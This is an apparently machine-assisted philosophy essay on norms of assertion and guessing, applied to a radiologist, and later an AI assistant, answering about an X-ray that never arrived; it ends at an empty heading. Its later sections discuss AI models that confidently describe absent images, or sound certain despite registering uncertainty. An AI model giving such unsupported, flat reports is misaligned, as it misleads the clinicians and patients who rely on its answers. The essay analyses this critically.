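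A truth norm gives speakers a reason to look for evidence, because checking is how they avoid saying false things. But the norm doesn't require evidence, so a lucky guess fully satisfies it. Experiments on whether ordinary people think assertions must be true have produced conflicting results. Markus Kneer reported in 2018 that participants tended to judge that people should assert certain false claims. According to *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification*, follow-up studies found a confound in that work, and once it was removed, participants again treated truth as essential.

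A belief norm requires only sincerity. It explains what is wrong with lying and with saying "Dogs bark, but I don't believe that they do". But it would have allowed Clifford's shipowner, who had talked himself into sincerely believing his ship was safe, to tell the emigrants that it was. That seems like a serious gap, which Jonathan Kvanvig closes by requiring the belief to be justified.

Jennifer Lackey argues that a speaker needs good grounds for an assertion but doesn't have to believe it. Her argument rests on "selfless assertions", in which a speaker recognizes that the evidence for a claim is strong enough for knowledge but can't believe it, for reasons unrelated to the evidence. In one example, a teacher's religious faith keeps her from believing in evolution, but she teaches it to her class because she can see that the evidence supports it. Lackey thinks the teacher speaks properly.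 If so, proper assertion requires neither belief nor knowledge, since knowing something involves believing it. Under Lackey's norm, it must be reasonable for the speaker to believe the claim, and she must assert it at least partly for that reason.

The shipowner fails this test and the teacher passes. But the norm also seems to allow some of Moore's absurd sentences. Zheng and colleagues describe a woman on a glass skywalk who has seen the inspection results but still expects the glass to give way. By Lackey's standard, she could say "The skywalk is safe, but I do not believe it is". Lackey therefore needs a separate explanation of why that sounds so bad.

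### The case that assertion is weak

In *Assertion is Weak*, Mandelkern and Dorst (2022) think most of this literature sets far too high a standard for assertion. They use "assertion" for any communicative use of a declarative sentence, and argue that people can sometimes properly assert things they don't know, aren't sure of, and even consider less than 50% likely.

Mandelkern and Dorst start with examples from ordinary conversation. John is bringing takeout, and Liam thinks there is a 55% chance that it will be Indian food. When someone asks what John will bring, Liam says, "He'll bring Indian. That's his favorite, after all." His answer would sound normal. In another case, Claire has bought 500 of the 2,000 tickets in an office lottery, and 1,500 coworkers have one each. If someone asks who will win, "It'll be Claire" seems fine to them, though the probability is only 25%. They expect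 some readers to disagree about this second case.

Their most awkward case for the knowledge norm is a game show. The host asks when the Seven Years' War started. The contestant says she doesn't know, except that it was in the 1700s, and the host tells her to guess. She says "The war started in 1760." She can't know this in any sense, however relaxed, because she has just said so. (The usual date is 1756, so she also breaks the truth norm.)

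Mandelkern and Dorst then draw the opposite conclusion from the conversational evidence. Once Liam has said he doesn't know what John will bring, and Mark has pressed him for an answer anyway, it would be mad for Mark to respond to that answer with "How do you know?" People can reply to a flat statement with "Are you sure?", but "Do you think that?" is peculiar. We should expect this if speakers have to believe what they say but don't have to be sure of it. We also get people to make flat statements about an election by asking what they think will happen. If we asked what they were certain of, we would learn only that the election will take place.

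Moore's paradox is harder for them to explain, and their treatment of it is ingenious. The contestant can say "The war started in 1760" or "I don't know when it started", but she can't say "The war started in 1760, but I don't know whether it did". If the combined sentence were bad only because she lacked knowledge, her plain guess would be just as bad, and it isn't. "Miriam lost, but I wouldn't bet my life that she lost" also sounds wrong, though surely no norm requires us to be willing to bet our lives on everything we say.

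Mandelkern and Dorst suggest that speakers must act as if they were certain while making an assertion, but may stop immediately afterwards. Orders seem to work similarly, since "Close the door! I don't know if you will" is also odd. Mandelkern and Dorst admit they have no idea why such a rule would exist.

### What makes a guess good

Even if people can assert things they consider improbable, something must stop them from saying just anything. Mandelkern and Dorst propose that you should say the strongest thing you believe about the question, and that you believe whatever follows from your best guess. Their theory of guesses comes from an earlier paper, *Good Guesses* (Dorst and Mandelkern 2021), which imagines that Latif has to choose between four law schools. Going by past applicants, the chances are 38% for Yale, 30% for Harvard, 20% for Stanford and 12% for NYU.

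"Yale" is a natural guess about where he will go, and so is "Yale or Harvard". "Not Yale" is a weird guess, although at 62% it is much more probable than "Yale". "Yale, Stanford or NYU" is weird as well, and it is slightly more probable than "Yale or Harvard". So a good guess can't simply be a probable one. Dorst and Mandelkern propose that guessers trade accuracy against informativeness, and that the expected value of a guess g is

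P(g) × Jˢ.

P(g) is the probability that the guess g is true, and s is the share of possible answers that it rules out. J, which is at least 1, measures how much the guesser cares about being informative. A true guess is worth Jˢ and a false one is worth 0.

When J = 5, "Yale or Harvard" has a value of 0.68 × √5, or 1.52, because its probability is 0.68 and it rules out half the answers. "Yale" has a probability of 0.38 and rules out three quarters of the answers, so its value is 0.38 × 5^(3/4), or 1.27. The table gives the values for three levels of J.

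| Guess | Probability | Share of answers ruled out | Value if J = 1 | Value if J = 5 | Value if J = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the four | 100% | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Yale, Harvard or Stanford | 88% | 1/4 | 0.88 | 1.32 | 1.64 |
| Yale or Harvard | 68% | 1/2 | 0.68 | 1.52 | 2.36 |
| Yale | 38% | 3/4 | 0.38 | 1.27 | 2.45 |

Someone who cares only about avoiding error does not narrow the answer down at all, while someone who strongly values informative answers says "Yale". Nobody should say "Harvard", because "Yale" is just as informative and more likely to be true.

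Suppose the radiologist's possible answers are normal, pneumonia, a fracture and a tumor, with probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%. Rather alarmingly, "normal" is then her best guess as soon as J exceeds about 1.7, which is a very mild preference for informative answers. But Dorst and Mandelkern distinguish having a best guess, which is a state of mind, from saying it. If somebody threatens to punch you for a wrong answer, you should keep quiet, though your best guess stays the same.

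Best guesses also depend on how someone puts the question. Suppose the scan comes from an emergency department where 40% of scans are normal, 25% show pneumonia, 20% a fracture and 15% a tumor. The best one-word guess about what the scan shows is "normal", but the best guess about whether it is normal is "no", because 60% of scans aren't. Dorst and Mandelkern accept this kind of result, but *A puzzle about guessing and inquiry* (2024) presents it as a conflict between plausible theories of guessing and the demand that a rational person's guesses fit together. A doctor who hears "normal" without knowing which question the radiologist had in mind could easily overestimate the chance that the scan is normal.

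In *Good Guesses as Accuracy-Specificity Tradeoffs*, Skipper keeps the idea of a trade-off but argues that this formula for it violates plausible constraints on good guesses. In *Better permissible guesses*, Linnemann and Azhar (2024) offer another alternative to the formula.

### How defenders of stronger norms reply

One reply is that Liam and the contestant are predicting or guessing, not asserting, and that those are different speech acts with looser rules. Mandelkern and Dorst don't object to finer distinctions, but they want a way to tell assertions from guesses without appealing to the norms. If "assertion" just means the kind of statement that requires knowledge, then the knowledge norm is true by definition and has no bearing on how people should talk.

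Defenders can also say that the host has waived the rule. A teacher who urges a shy class to guess can't then ask "How do you know?" of the first pupil who tries. This would explain why the question is out of place in the cases Mandelkern and Dorst rely on. Some defenders add that "My guess is that the war started in 1760" sounds better than the bare statement. If a plain declarative signals knowledge, people who have just said they don't know should prefer the longer version.

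A different objection to the rule about acting certain is that it doesn't protect hearers, who rely on what people tell them. The rule only requires speakers to appear certain, so some other rule has to keep assertions reliable. Defenders expect that other rule to require knowledge.

Another option is to keep the knowledge norm but loosen what counts as knowledge. Keith DeRose holds that the standards for "knowing" shift with the conversation, so perhaps Liam does know, by the undemanding standards of a chat about dinner. This won't help with the contestant. Sanford Goldberg instead lets the norm itself vary. He holds that the support a speaker needs depends partly on what everyone involved can reasonably assume about the hearer's needs and the quality of the available information. Knowledge may be the default, but some settings require less and others perhaps more.

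This is close to the view of Mandelkern and Dorst, who agree that in some settings people should say only what they are certain of. A game show contestant may answer without knowing because the host and the audience can see that the contestant is guessing. A doctor waiting for a scan result can't see whether the radiologist is guessing. So the game show example plausibly refutes the knowledge norm as a universal rule, but it doesn't justify a radiologist guessing without saying so.

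### Four replies about the missing scan

The table shows how each norm applies to four things the radiologist might say, assuming that her records are accurate, that the missing scans resemble the rest, and that she has checked the message properly.

| Norm | "The scan shows no abnormality" | "It is probably normal" | "Most scans sent here are normal" | "No image came through" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
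| Knowledge | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Truth | Only if the scan is in fact normal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Belief | Only if she believes it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reasonable belief | No, unless 70% is enough for belief | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Best guess (weak assertion) | Only where a guess will do | Yes | Yes, but it isn't an answer | Yes, but it isn't an answer |

Nearly all the disagreement is about the flat statement. The other replies are acceptable because she has good evidence for what each one claims, even though none of it comes from the scan.

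Under the truth norm, the radiologist's flat statement that the scan shows no abnormality is proper 70% of the time, but she can't tell which times. The norm may be a fair standard for judging her afterwards, but it can't guide her when she speaks, except by giving her a reason to find out. The belief norm, more strangely, forbids the statement to a careful radiologist who suspends judgment but permits it to a careless one who has jumped to that conclusion. Lackey's norm avoids this because it is based on what it would be reasonable to believe. Whether she may make the statement then depends on how probable something must be before it is reasonable to believe it, and 70% is low for anyone who would suspend judgment about a lottery ticket.

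Mandelkern and Dorst would let her say it in a guessing game, but probably not in a hospital. They discuss someone who urgently needs to deposit a check and asks whether the bank is open. If you aren't sure, they say, you shouldn't reply "It's open", because it matters to the person whether you know, but you can say "I think it's open". Whether she knows matters at least as much to the doctor.

Their theory supports the last two replies less than one might expect. In *Good Guesses*, the basic rule of conversation is to communicate your best guess about the question under discussion. "No image came through" doesn't rule out any answer to "What does this X-ray show?" It's more like "I don't want to guess", which Dorst and Mandelkern treat as opting out of the question. That seems right about the X-ray question, but a doctor who hears the reply now has a more urgent question, how to get the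 image through, and the reply is very informative about that.

### True but misleading

The flat statement has a defect that none of these verdicts captures. "The scan shows no abnormality" implies that somebody looked at the scan.

One of Grice's maxims of conversation is "Do not say that for which you lack adequate evidence," and the doctor assumes that the radiologist is following it. Adequate evidence about a scan normally comes from looking at it, or from someone else who has. So the doctor concludes that the radiologist, or a colleague she is relying on, has looked.

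We can test for the implication by trying to take it back. "The scan shows no abnormality, but nobody has looked at it" sounds almost as odd as one of Moore's sentences, while "The patient is probably fine, but nobody has looked at the scan" doesn't. Much of the oddness comes from the words "the scan shows", which present the claim as a finding.

If the radiologist gave this reply after each of 1,000 failed uploads, she would be right about the scan 700 times, but she would mislead the doctor into thinking she had read it all 1,000 times. The 700 replies that happen to be correct satisfy the truth norm. Yet the doctor has no reason to send the file again, and can't tell those cases from the 300 in which the patient needs treatment. "Your ticket lost" is misleading in the same way in the lottery example, because it suggests that the speaker has heard the result.

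### What hedges and guesses require

According to Benton and van Elswyk's *Hedged Assertion*, a speaker who uses a declarative sentence is committed to the world being as the sentence states. When a radiologist says of a scan, "It is probably normal", this is better understood as a full commitment to a weaker claim than as a half-hearted commitment to the scan's being normal. If the scan turns out to show a tumor, she wasn't wrong to call it probably normal, given the evidence she had. But she does have to support "probably", which she can do by citing the records if the doctor asks how she knows. A radiologist with no records who said the same thing would be asserting a probability without support, and she would violate the knowledge norm just as seriously as if she had left out "probably".

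"I think it's normal" is mainly a claim about the speaker. She must think so, and saying it usually suggests that she doesn't know. "My guess is that it's normal" requires less. She only needs to consider the answer at least as likely as any rival, even if she doesn't consider it likely overall. She couldn't properly guess "a tumor" if she thought a tumor 10% likely and a normal scan 70% likely. When the possibilities are equally likely, she can guess any of them, and Dorst and Mandelkern accept "heads" as a guess about a fair coin. So a person with no evidence can guess properly, but the guess will be worth nothing to the listener.

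Mandelkern and Dorst see two ways to understand a sentence like "The war, and I'm just guessing here, started in 1760". The speaker may be asserting something about her guess, or she may be performing two speech acts, one stating the date and the other softening that claim. On both readings, the listener learns how much to rely on the date, which he couldn't tell from the bare statement.

Hedging does not reliably remove the suggestion that the speaker has looked at the evidence. If a radiologist who hasn't seen a scan says "It is probably normal" or "I think it's normal", she can sound as if she is cautiously reading a blurry image. She can prevent the misunderstanding by naming her source, as in "Going by our records, it's probably normal, but I haven't seen it".

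### "I don't know" needs support too

A reply that declines to answer is still an assertion and can be false, even though it can look safe. "I don't know" is false if the speaker does know and hasn't bothered to think.

Saying "I don't know" can also mislead. If a doctor asks what an X-ray shows and a radiologist who never received the image gives this answer, the doctor may well suppose that the radiologist studied it and couldn't interpret it. The doctor would then naturally ask a second radiologist, who doesn't have the image either.

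A speaker can assert "The contract doesn't say" only after reading the whole contract, or at least every part where the subject might come up. Someone who has skimmed two pages can say only "I haven't found it yet". "Nobody can know" is a stronger claim still, because it covers everyone's evidence. To assert it, the speaker needs a reason to think that no file or expert could settle the matter, as with tomorrow's coin toss.

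A radiologist who sees no image with a message can usually say "No image came through" on that basis, though she would be wrong if the hospital's software had put the file in another folder. "I can't see an image with your message" is a weaker claim and would still be true in that case. She has no evidence for the stronger claim "You forgot to attach it", because a forgotten attachment and a failed upload look the same to her.

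## Do norms for human speakers apply to a machine?

Suppose the hospital's AI assistant, instead of the radiologist, answers the doctor's message about the missing X-ray with "The scan shows no abnormality". The assistant has broken a norm of assertion only if it has asserted something. Philosophers disagree about whether language models can make assertions, and many doubt that current models do so in the full sense. But the doctor will rely on the sentence either way, which is reason enough to hold the assistant's output to some standard of evidence. Setting such a standard does not require assuming that the assistant has a mind.

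### Function and sanction

Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that anything capable of assertion must meet two requirements. Its outputs must have a descriptive function, meaning they are supposed to be true or informative, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it.

A model that has only been pre-trained has no descriptive function, because its outputs only have to be likely continuations of a text. But developers then fine-tune some models for correctness, or for groundedness, which means that sources support what the model writes. Butlin and Viebahn accept that these models may have a descriptive function.

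Butlin and Viebahn think chatbots can't be sanctioned for what they say. Williams and Bayne (2024) explain in *Chatting with Bots* that, on this view, sanctions work only if listeners keep track of a speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Users can track a chatbot's reliability, and training on human ratings may make a model sensitive to their judgments. But a bad rating can't harm a system that has no interests, and Butlin and Viebahn suggest that having interests would probably require being conscious or caring about something.

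They illustrate the point with a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings and that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough presses. The thermometer responds to its loss of credibility, but it seems implausible that the device asserts the temperature or that pressing the button punishes it.

Williams and Bayne reply that the thermometer lacks much more than interests. It can't defend or explain a reading, or switch from reporting temperatures to telling a story. If engineers added these abilities, along with something like beliefs, it would be less obvious that the thermometer asserts nothing. Williams and Bayne also doubt that losing credibility is bad for toddlers in any robust sense, yet toddlers seem at least close to making assertions. Butlin and Viebahn could answer that toddlers plainly have other interests, which chatbots may not.

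### Assertion by degrees

Williams and Bayne take seriously the case that chatbots make assertions. Chatbots have a descriptive function. They also use words for different purposes, and people judge the results differently. Nobody minds if a chatbot invents an X-ray for a short story, but researchers who complain about hallucinations assume that other outputs present things as facts. Chatbots also do much of what we expect of people who assert something. They defend their claims, give reasons, mostly avoid contradicting themselves, and withdraw claims that turn out to be wrong.

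The case against applying human norms to chatbots is that chatbots don't understand their words, have no beliefs or intentions, can't keep track of what their listeners think, and stand in the wrong relation to the norms. Williams and Bayne answer that chatbots may have each of these abilities in part. A blind person can partly grasp the word "red" from its connections to other words, and perhaps a model trained only on text can too. As evidence of something like belief, they cite Marks and Tegmark, who found patterns of internal activity in two of Meta's Llama models that tracked whether a statement was true. By altering this activity, Marks and Tegmark could make the models treat false statements as true. The evidence was weakest for reasoning about other people's minds, which Williams and Bayne called brittle at best in the models of 2024.

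Williams and Bayne conclude that chatbots are "proto-asserters". A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today is doing something like what her older brother does when he says that he went to the zoo, but she only partly grasps the words, her listener's state of mind and the rules of assertion. Williams and Bayne think children learn to assert gradually, much as they learn to walk. Green and Michel, whom they quote, doubt that anything can be a speech act "in part", because asserting, promising and betting seem to be all or nothing.

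The middle position plausibly describes what chatbots can do, but it doesn't settle which norms apply to them. Parents correct a toddler who calls a rhinoceros a dinosaur, but they don't hold her to the standards of an expert witness, and nobody depends on her for a diagnosis. People do depend on chatbots for medical information, so we shouldn't be as indulgent with chatbots as we are with toddlers.

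### Respect and make-believe

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, denies that current models can assert anything. When people successfully share knowledge by telling each other things, the speaker cares about getting things right for the listener. Almotahari calls this discursive respect, a disposition to take the other person's goal in the conversation properly into account and act accordingly. Within a joint project, we owe this respect to anyone who shows it to us. You owe a friend an apology or an explanation if you walk off while they are mid-sentence, but you owe a chatbot nothing if you close the browser tab while it is replying. Almotahari infers that chatbots don't have discursive respect for us, and so can't cooperate or assert.

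One objection is that a sufficiently reliable model could pass on knowledge without respecting anyone. Almotahari agrees, but compares this to macaques informing each other with signals, and reserves "assertion" for the human way of sharing knowledge. Very young children don't assert things in this technical sense either, though they constantly do in the everyday sense.

A more serious problem is that closing the tab may test the wrong thing. Almotahari suggests that we owe chatbots no discursive respect because discourtesy can't harm them. But a system that can't be harmed might still be disposed to give listeners what they need, reliably adjusting its replies to their goals. Almotahari would say that this disposition doesn't amount to respect unless it obliges us to reciprocate. But then it is unclear why a listener would need the speaker to have respect, rather than just this disposition,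 to learn from what it says.

In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) goes further and argues that the outputs of current chatbots are literally meaningless. On some theories, words refer to things through a chain of earlier uses that each speaker intends to continue. On others, meaning depends on a speaker's intention to communicate, or on following conventions that the speaker could have broken. Mallory argues that chatbots meet none of these conditions. On this view, when we talk to a chatbot, we are playing a game of make-believe in which its text is a prop, much as a doll is a prop when children pretend it's a baby.

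People can learn facts from make-believe. If someone tells you that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, you find out where the town is by pretending that Italy is a boot. In the same way, you can learn from Siri that the capital of Burkina Faso is Ouagadougou. Williams and Bayne object that Mallory sees no deep difference between chatbots and calculators in their capacity for speech acts, although chatbots seem much closer to human speakers in substance as well as appearance.

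If Mallory is right, the norms for speakers don't apply to chatbots, but we can still judge chatbots as we judge instruments. A thermometer that displays 37.0°C when its probe is unplugged violates no norm of assertion, but no hospital would want it. An assistant that reports clear lungs when no image has arrived has the same fault, so we can object to mirages even if machines don't assert anything.

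### Who answers for a false statement?

Human speakers can be asked to explain or apologize when they say something false. If a chatbot can't be held responsible in this way, perhaps the company behind it can. Philip Nickel compares artificial speech to the speech of an eight-year-old girl whose father sends her to buy flour. The father is responsible for what she says. Green and Michel discuss a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and implicitly endorses whatever the system writes. Philosophers call this proxy assertion.

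Williams and Bayne point out that a general-purpose chatbot usually has no one in the father's position, because nobody has endorsed all its outputs in advance. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, adds that speakers owe the truth to particular people. For example, someone who tells you a bank's Sunday hours owes it to you, not to the public, to get them right.

Löhr imagines Alexa 2.0, a home assistant that keeps learning after purchase. You tell it to turn on the oven at six, but you come home to cold food. Amazon's technicians find no defect and remind you that Alexa is still learning. Nobody at Amazon could have predicted or controlled this particular error, so it seems wrong to resent the company, but Alexa doesn't seem capable of taking responsibility either. Löhr calls this a speech act responsibility gap. We can either broaden our idea of responsibility to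 include some chatbots, which Löhr prefers, or accept that they don't really speak and that we have no words for what they do.

Much of this gap arises because, in the example, the product changes after sale and the manual warns buyers to expect mistakes. With the failed X-ray upload, by contrast, a developer or hospital can foresee the problem because Asadi and colleagues have published their results on mirages, and can test for it before using a model and add a check for missing files. Löhr accepts that companies are responsible for defective products, and an assistant that describes absent X-rays looks like a defective product. The argument for a gap is more convincing for isolated errors that no reasonable test would have caught.

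### Is machine abstention a form of suspended judgment?

Schuster (2024) asks in *Abstaining Machine Learning* whether a machine that abstains is doing anything like suspending judgment. Schuster analyzes classifiers, which are programs that choose from a fixed list of answers, such as "malignant" and "benign" for a tumor. An abstaining classifier can also choose none of them.

A program may abstain because the input is an outlier, too unlike anything in its training data. One that has learned to identify dog breeds, for example, should abstain when it gets a picture of a cat. The input can also be ambiguous, like a dog with the size of a retriever and the coat of a Labrador. Schuster links these cases to two kinds of justification for suspending judgment. An outlier gives a positive reason to abstain, much as knowing that a lottery is fair gives a person a positive reason to suspend judgment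 on which ticket will win. Ambiguity gives only a "privative" reason, the lack of enough support for any answer.

Missing evidence is hard to classify in this scheme because it may provide both positive and privative reasons to abstain. A blank X-ray is an obvious outlier, which is evidence that the classifier can't do its job, so it should provide a positive reason. It also contains no evidence about the patient and so doesn't support any answer, and Schuster counts having little or no evidence as a privative reason to suspend judgment.

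Schuster also distinguishes two ways of building a system that abstains. In an attached design, a separate component decides when to abstain. It may reject unfamiliar inputs before the predictor runs, or withhold the predictor's answer when confidence is too low. In a merged design, a single program learns to choose between "malignant", "benign" and "abstain".

Schuster finds merged abstention closer to suspended judgment than attached abstention is. A person who suspends judgment about whether a tumor is malignant takes an attitude to that question, and a merged system responds to the same question by abstaining. In an attached system, the predictor may already have answered "benign", and the separate component answers a different question, whether the predictor's answer is certain enough.

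A merged system can learn to abstain in two ways. People can label some training examples, such as blurred images, "abstain". Or they can give every example an ordinary label and set a small penalty for abstaining, say 0.2, compared with 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Schuster thinks the second method more closely resembles suspending judgment, because the first makes abstention just another correct answer to learn.

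This ranking depends on what suspending judgment involves. Raleigh holds that it includes believing that one can't yet tell what the answer is. If so, a component that checks whether an answer is certain enough does something similar, and attached systems would be closer to suspension than Schuster allows.

Schuster does not cover generative AI, so the comparison only partly applies to language models. A language model produces "I don't know" by the same process as any other reply, so its abstentions seem merged. Training it on sample refusals resembles using "abstain" labels, and penalizing wrong answers more than abstentions resembles the alternative. Some language model systems also have attached parts, such as the second copy of a model that Madhusudhan and colleagues used to check answers.

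A classifier's "abstain" is a single output, whereas a language model can also give a reason for abstaining. The model can therefore be right to abstain and still give a false reason, such as "No image arrived" when the image arrived blank.

Schuster prefers merged systems partly because they can better explain their abstentions. That advantage disappears when a file is missing. Suppose the hospital's software refuses to send a request about an X-ray unless it includes an image. This is a very crude attached design, and nothing in it resembles suspended judgment. Yet "no image attached" is a good explanation, and the model can't invent a scan because it never receives the request.

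### What models expect of speakers

Williams and Bayne suggest that models may have implicitly learned the norms of assertion, because their behavior largely conforms to them. In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues tested a related ability using Moore's paradox, the absurdity of saying "Dogs bark, but I don't believe that they do". They tested Claude Haiku 5.5 and 11 open models from the Qwen, K2 and Gemma families, each with and without written reasoning.

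The researchers took 200 simple statements, such as "The side gate is closed", and gave each one three endings: "but that's okay" (an ordinary sentence), "but I don't believe that" (a Moore sentence) and "but it isn't" (a contradiction). They asked the models whether a speaker, Robin, made sense. Overall, the models, like people, accepted the ordinary sentences most often, the Moore sentences less often and the contradictions least often. Most rewordings of the Moore sentences made no difference.

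The models' judgments also depended on whether Robin was asserting the sentence. When Robin was reading the first half from a worksheet, the models accepted the Moore sentences 53 percentage points more often with reasoning and 40 points more often without. For the ordinary sentences, the increases were only 6 and 15 points, respectively.

Zheng and colleagues then described 12 situations that differed in the facts, in Robin's evidence and beliefs, and in whether Robin was asserting anything. The models rated how likely Robin was to make a statement, deny it, profess ignorance or utter the Moore sentence. The researchers compared these ratings with what different norms permit. Ratings from the Qwen and Gemma models and Haiku best matched a belief norm. When the K2 models reasoned, their ratings matched a norm that requires justification equally well.

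The two norms differ in cases like the glass skywalk, where Robin has good evidence that the skywalk is safe but believes it isn't. A justification norm forbids Robin from saying the skywalk is unsafe, but nearly all the models treated that claim as something Robin might say.

Next, the researchers gave the models a sentence and asked which situations Robin might be in. A model that applied its own expectations about speakers would choose only situations in which it had expected Robin to say that sentence. Most models didn't do this. Haiku, all the Gemma models and most of the Qwen models had ruled out Robin saying "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is" in the skywalk case, but when they were given the sentence, they accepted that case as a possible explanation. With reasoning, the models in each family accepted 27–58% of the situations they had ruled out, compared with 2–34% without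 it.

The models' written reasoning may explain why. The Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore in more than 89% of their written reasoning, and models often applied a memorized rule about the paradox. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers. They caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, and that larger commercial models may behave differently.

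The models were also predicting what Robin would say, not judging what Robin ought to say or deciding what to assert themselves. The prediction could be accurate, since someone convinced that a skywalk is unsafe will probably say so, whatever the inspectors found. Still, the mismatch weakens the suggestion that models have learned a norm they apply consistently. A belief norm would also be no better for the radiology assistant than for a radiologist who has jumped to a conclusion.

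### No certificate, no verdict

*Upholding Epistemic Agency* (Jülich, 2026) instead proposes a rule for a system's outputs. In high-stakes domains, a system may assert or deny a claim only if it can produce a certificate that other people can inspect and challenge. The certificate might combine cited records with a computation that an auditor can check. Without a certificate, the system must return "Undetermined" and give a reason.

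The idea comes from the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that a mathematical statement isn't true or false until someone has a proof or a refutation. For example, if nobody can show whether the digit 7 appears infinitely often in pi, Brouwer would not accept that it either does or doesn't. Jülich adopts Brouwer's refusal to give a verdict without proof, but not his theory of truth. "Undetermined" means that the system isn't entitled to a verdict, not that the patient is neither healthy nor ill. Jülich also says that the proposal makes no psychological claim about machines. The proposal therefore doesn't depend on whether the system has beliefs or interests, or whether its outputs count as assertions.

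High confidence isn't enough for a verdict, because confidence scores and statistical guarantees often describe performance over a whole class of cases and don't specify when a flat statement about one case is warranted. But they can form part of a certificate. Jülich also argues that "Undetermined" can't be optional, because a system that always asserted or denied, always with a sound certificate, would need a method for settling every question it accepted.

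The rule handles the failed upload well. "The scan is normal" needs a certificate about this patient, and there is none without an image. The hospital's records could support "About 70% of the scans sent here are normal", and the log of the request could support "No image came through". The rule restricts only flat verdicts, so the assistant could presumably give the base rate alongside "Undetermined".

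A certificate has to be relevant to the claim it supports, though. Some of Jülich's examples concern the model's own calculations, such as a proof that one score exceeds another by a certain margin. An assistant could prove that about its scores for a blank image without showing anything about the patient's lungs. Jülich therefore also requires evidence that meets a declared public standard, and for a scan, much of the work would go into satisfying that requirement.

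Certifying claims could take a lot of work, because someone has to set the standard, build the checks and deal with challenges. If certifying each reading took a radiologist five minutes, 1,000 scans would take about 83 hours, perhaps more time than the assistant saved. Jülich's scheme includes declared limits on resources, but tighter limits would leave more claims undetermined, including many that the model would have got right. In an emergency, the resulting delay could harm a patient.

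Everyday questions are a harder test of the rule, which applies where outputs can affect public debate, legal status, health, liberty or similar basic interests. A chatbot therefore needs no certificate to name the capital of Burkina Faso, but ordinary questions often touch on health, such as how long to cook chicken or whether two painkillers are safe together. Jülich advises treating unclear cases as high-stakes if the potential harm is more than negligible. Applied strictly, this advice would make a general chatbot return "Undetermined" to many questions that it could answer correctly.

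The rule applies only in high-stakes domains, so it wouldn't stop a model from inventing a license plate number for a missing holiday photo. A full certificate would be excessive outside those domains, but checking whether a file has arrived takes almost no effort. If the software had let models describe an image only after confirming that it had arrived, there would have been no mirages in Phantom-0, where every image was missing.

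## When is an answer given without evidence a hallucination?

Jülich's rule would stop an assistant from calling an unseen scan normal even if the scan is normal. Researchers disagree about whether a true answer given without evidence is a hallucination, because some use the word for false statements and others for unsupported ones. When inputs are missing, a definition based on support works better, provided that a model's background knowledge counts as support along with its input.

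### Truth and support

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". OpenAI asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the researcher Adam Kalai's PhD dissertation, and it confidently gave three different titles, all wrong. A title that was right by luck would not have been a hallucination under this definition.

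*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) traces the word "hallucination" to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. In work on summarization, it came to mean any part of a summary that the document doesn't support, even if that part is true. Researchers then distinguished intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which the source neither supports nor contradicts. If a letter says that a patient is 45 and doesn't mention children, "She is 54" is intrinsic and "She has two children" is extrinsic.

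People later began asking models questions without giving them a document, and many researchers broadened "source" to include general knowledge of the world. The meaning of "extrinsic" also changed. *Why language models hallucinate*, the research paper behind OpenAI's post of the same name, describes extrinsic hallucinations as contradicting the training data or external reality, so a true statement that merely goes beyond the document would no longer qualify. The paper's example of an intrinsic hallucination is a miscount of the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, but the word has only one.

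Other definitions combine truth and support. Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, describe hallucination as fluent content that is "unsupported, incorrect, or internally inconsistent". They call one type "confabulation", in which a model answers without enough knowledge to support the answer, so its replies are arbitrary and often contradict each other when someone repeats the question.

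### Stating what counts as true

Liu and colleagues try to unite these definitions. They imagine giving a model a passage with Sherlock Holmes's address, 221B Baker Street, and asking where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who studies factual questions might disagree because the reply is true.

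Their proposal is that hallucination is inaccurate modeling of the world that shows in a model's output. Anyone who reports hallucinations should first specify a reference world (what counts as true for the task), a view (the part of that world the model can see) and a conflict policy (which source prevails when sources disagree). Each claim c in a reply to an input x is then true, false or unknown. If T(x, c) stands for that status, the reply contains a hallucination when

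T(x, c) = false

for at least one claim c.

An answer can be a hallucination even when the view is empty. In one example, a model given no documents says that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. This is a hallucination because the reference world is the official record, which lists Jon Fosse as the winner.

After the failed X-ray upload, the view is also empty, but whether "The scan is normal" is a hallucination depends on the reference world. If the reference world is the patient's actual scan, the claim is a hallucination only in the 30% of cases in which it is false. If the reference world is the contents of the doctor's request, the state of the patient's lungs is unknown, and under the formula a claim whose truth is unknown is not a hallucination.

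The proposal therefore doesn't fully cover the older definition from summarization, which counts unverifiable additions as hallucinations. A tester could cover these additions too by assuming that anything the source omits is false. Liu and colleagues do this for a web page, where the assumption works because the page's code lists every button. But under the same assumption, a medical letter that doesn't mention the patient's heart would imply that the patient has no heart.

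The proposal is also unclear about whether the cause of an error matters. Liu and colleagues want to reserve "hallucination" for errors that come from a wrong internal picture of the world. They exclude cases in which a model registers its uncertainty but has learned to sound confident anyway. Their formula, however, depends only on the output. Suppose a model detects that no image arrived and describes one regardless. The formula counts its reply as a hallucination, even though the false claims don't come from a wrong internal picture.

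Even so, stating the reference world is good practice. Liu and colleagues point out that a 40% reduction in hallucinations is hard to interpret unless the researchers say what they measured.

### Lucky guesses and faithful errors

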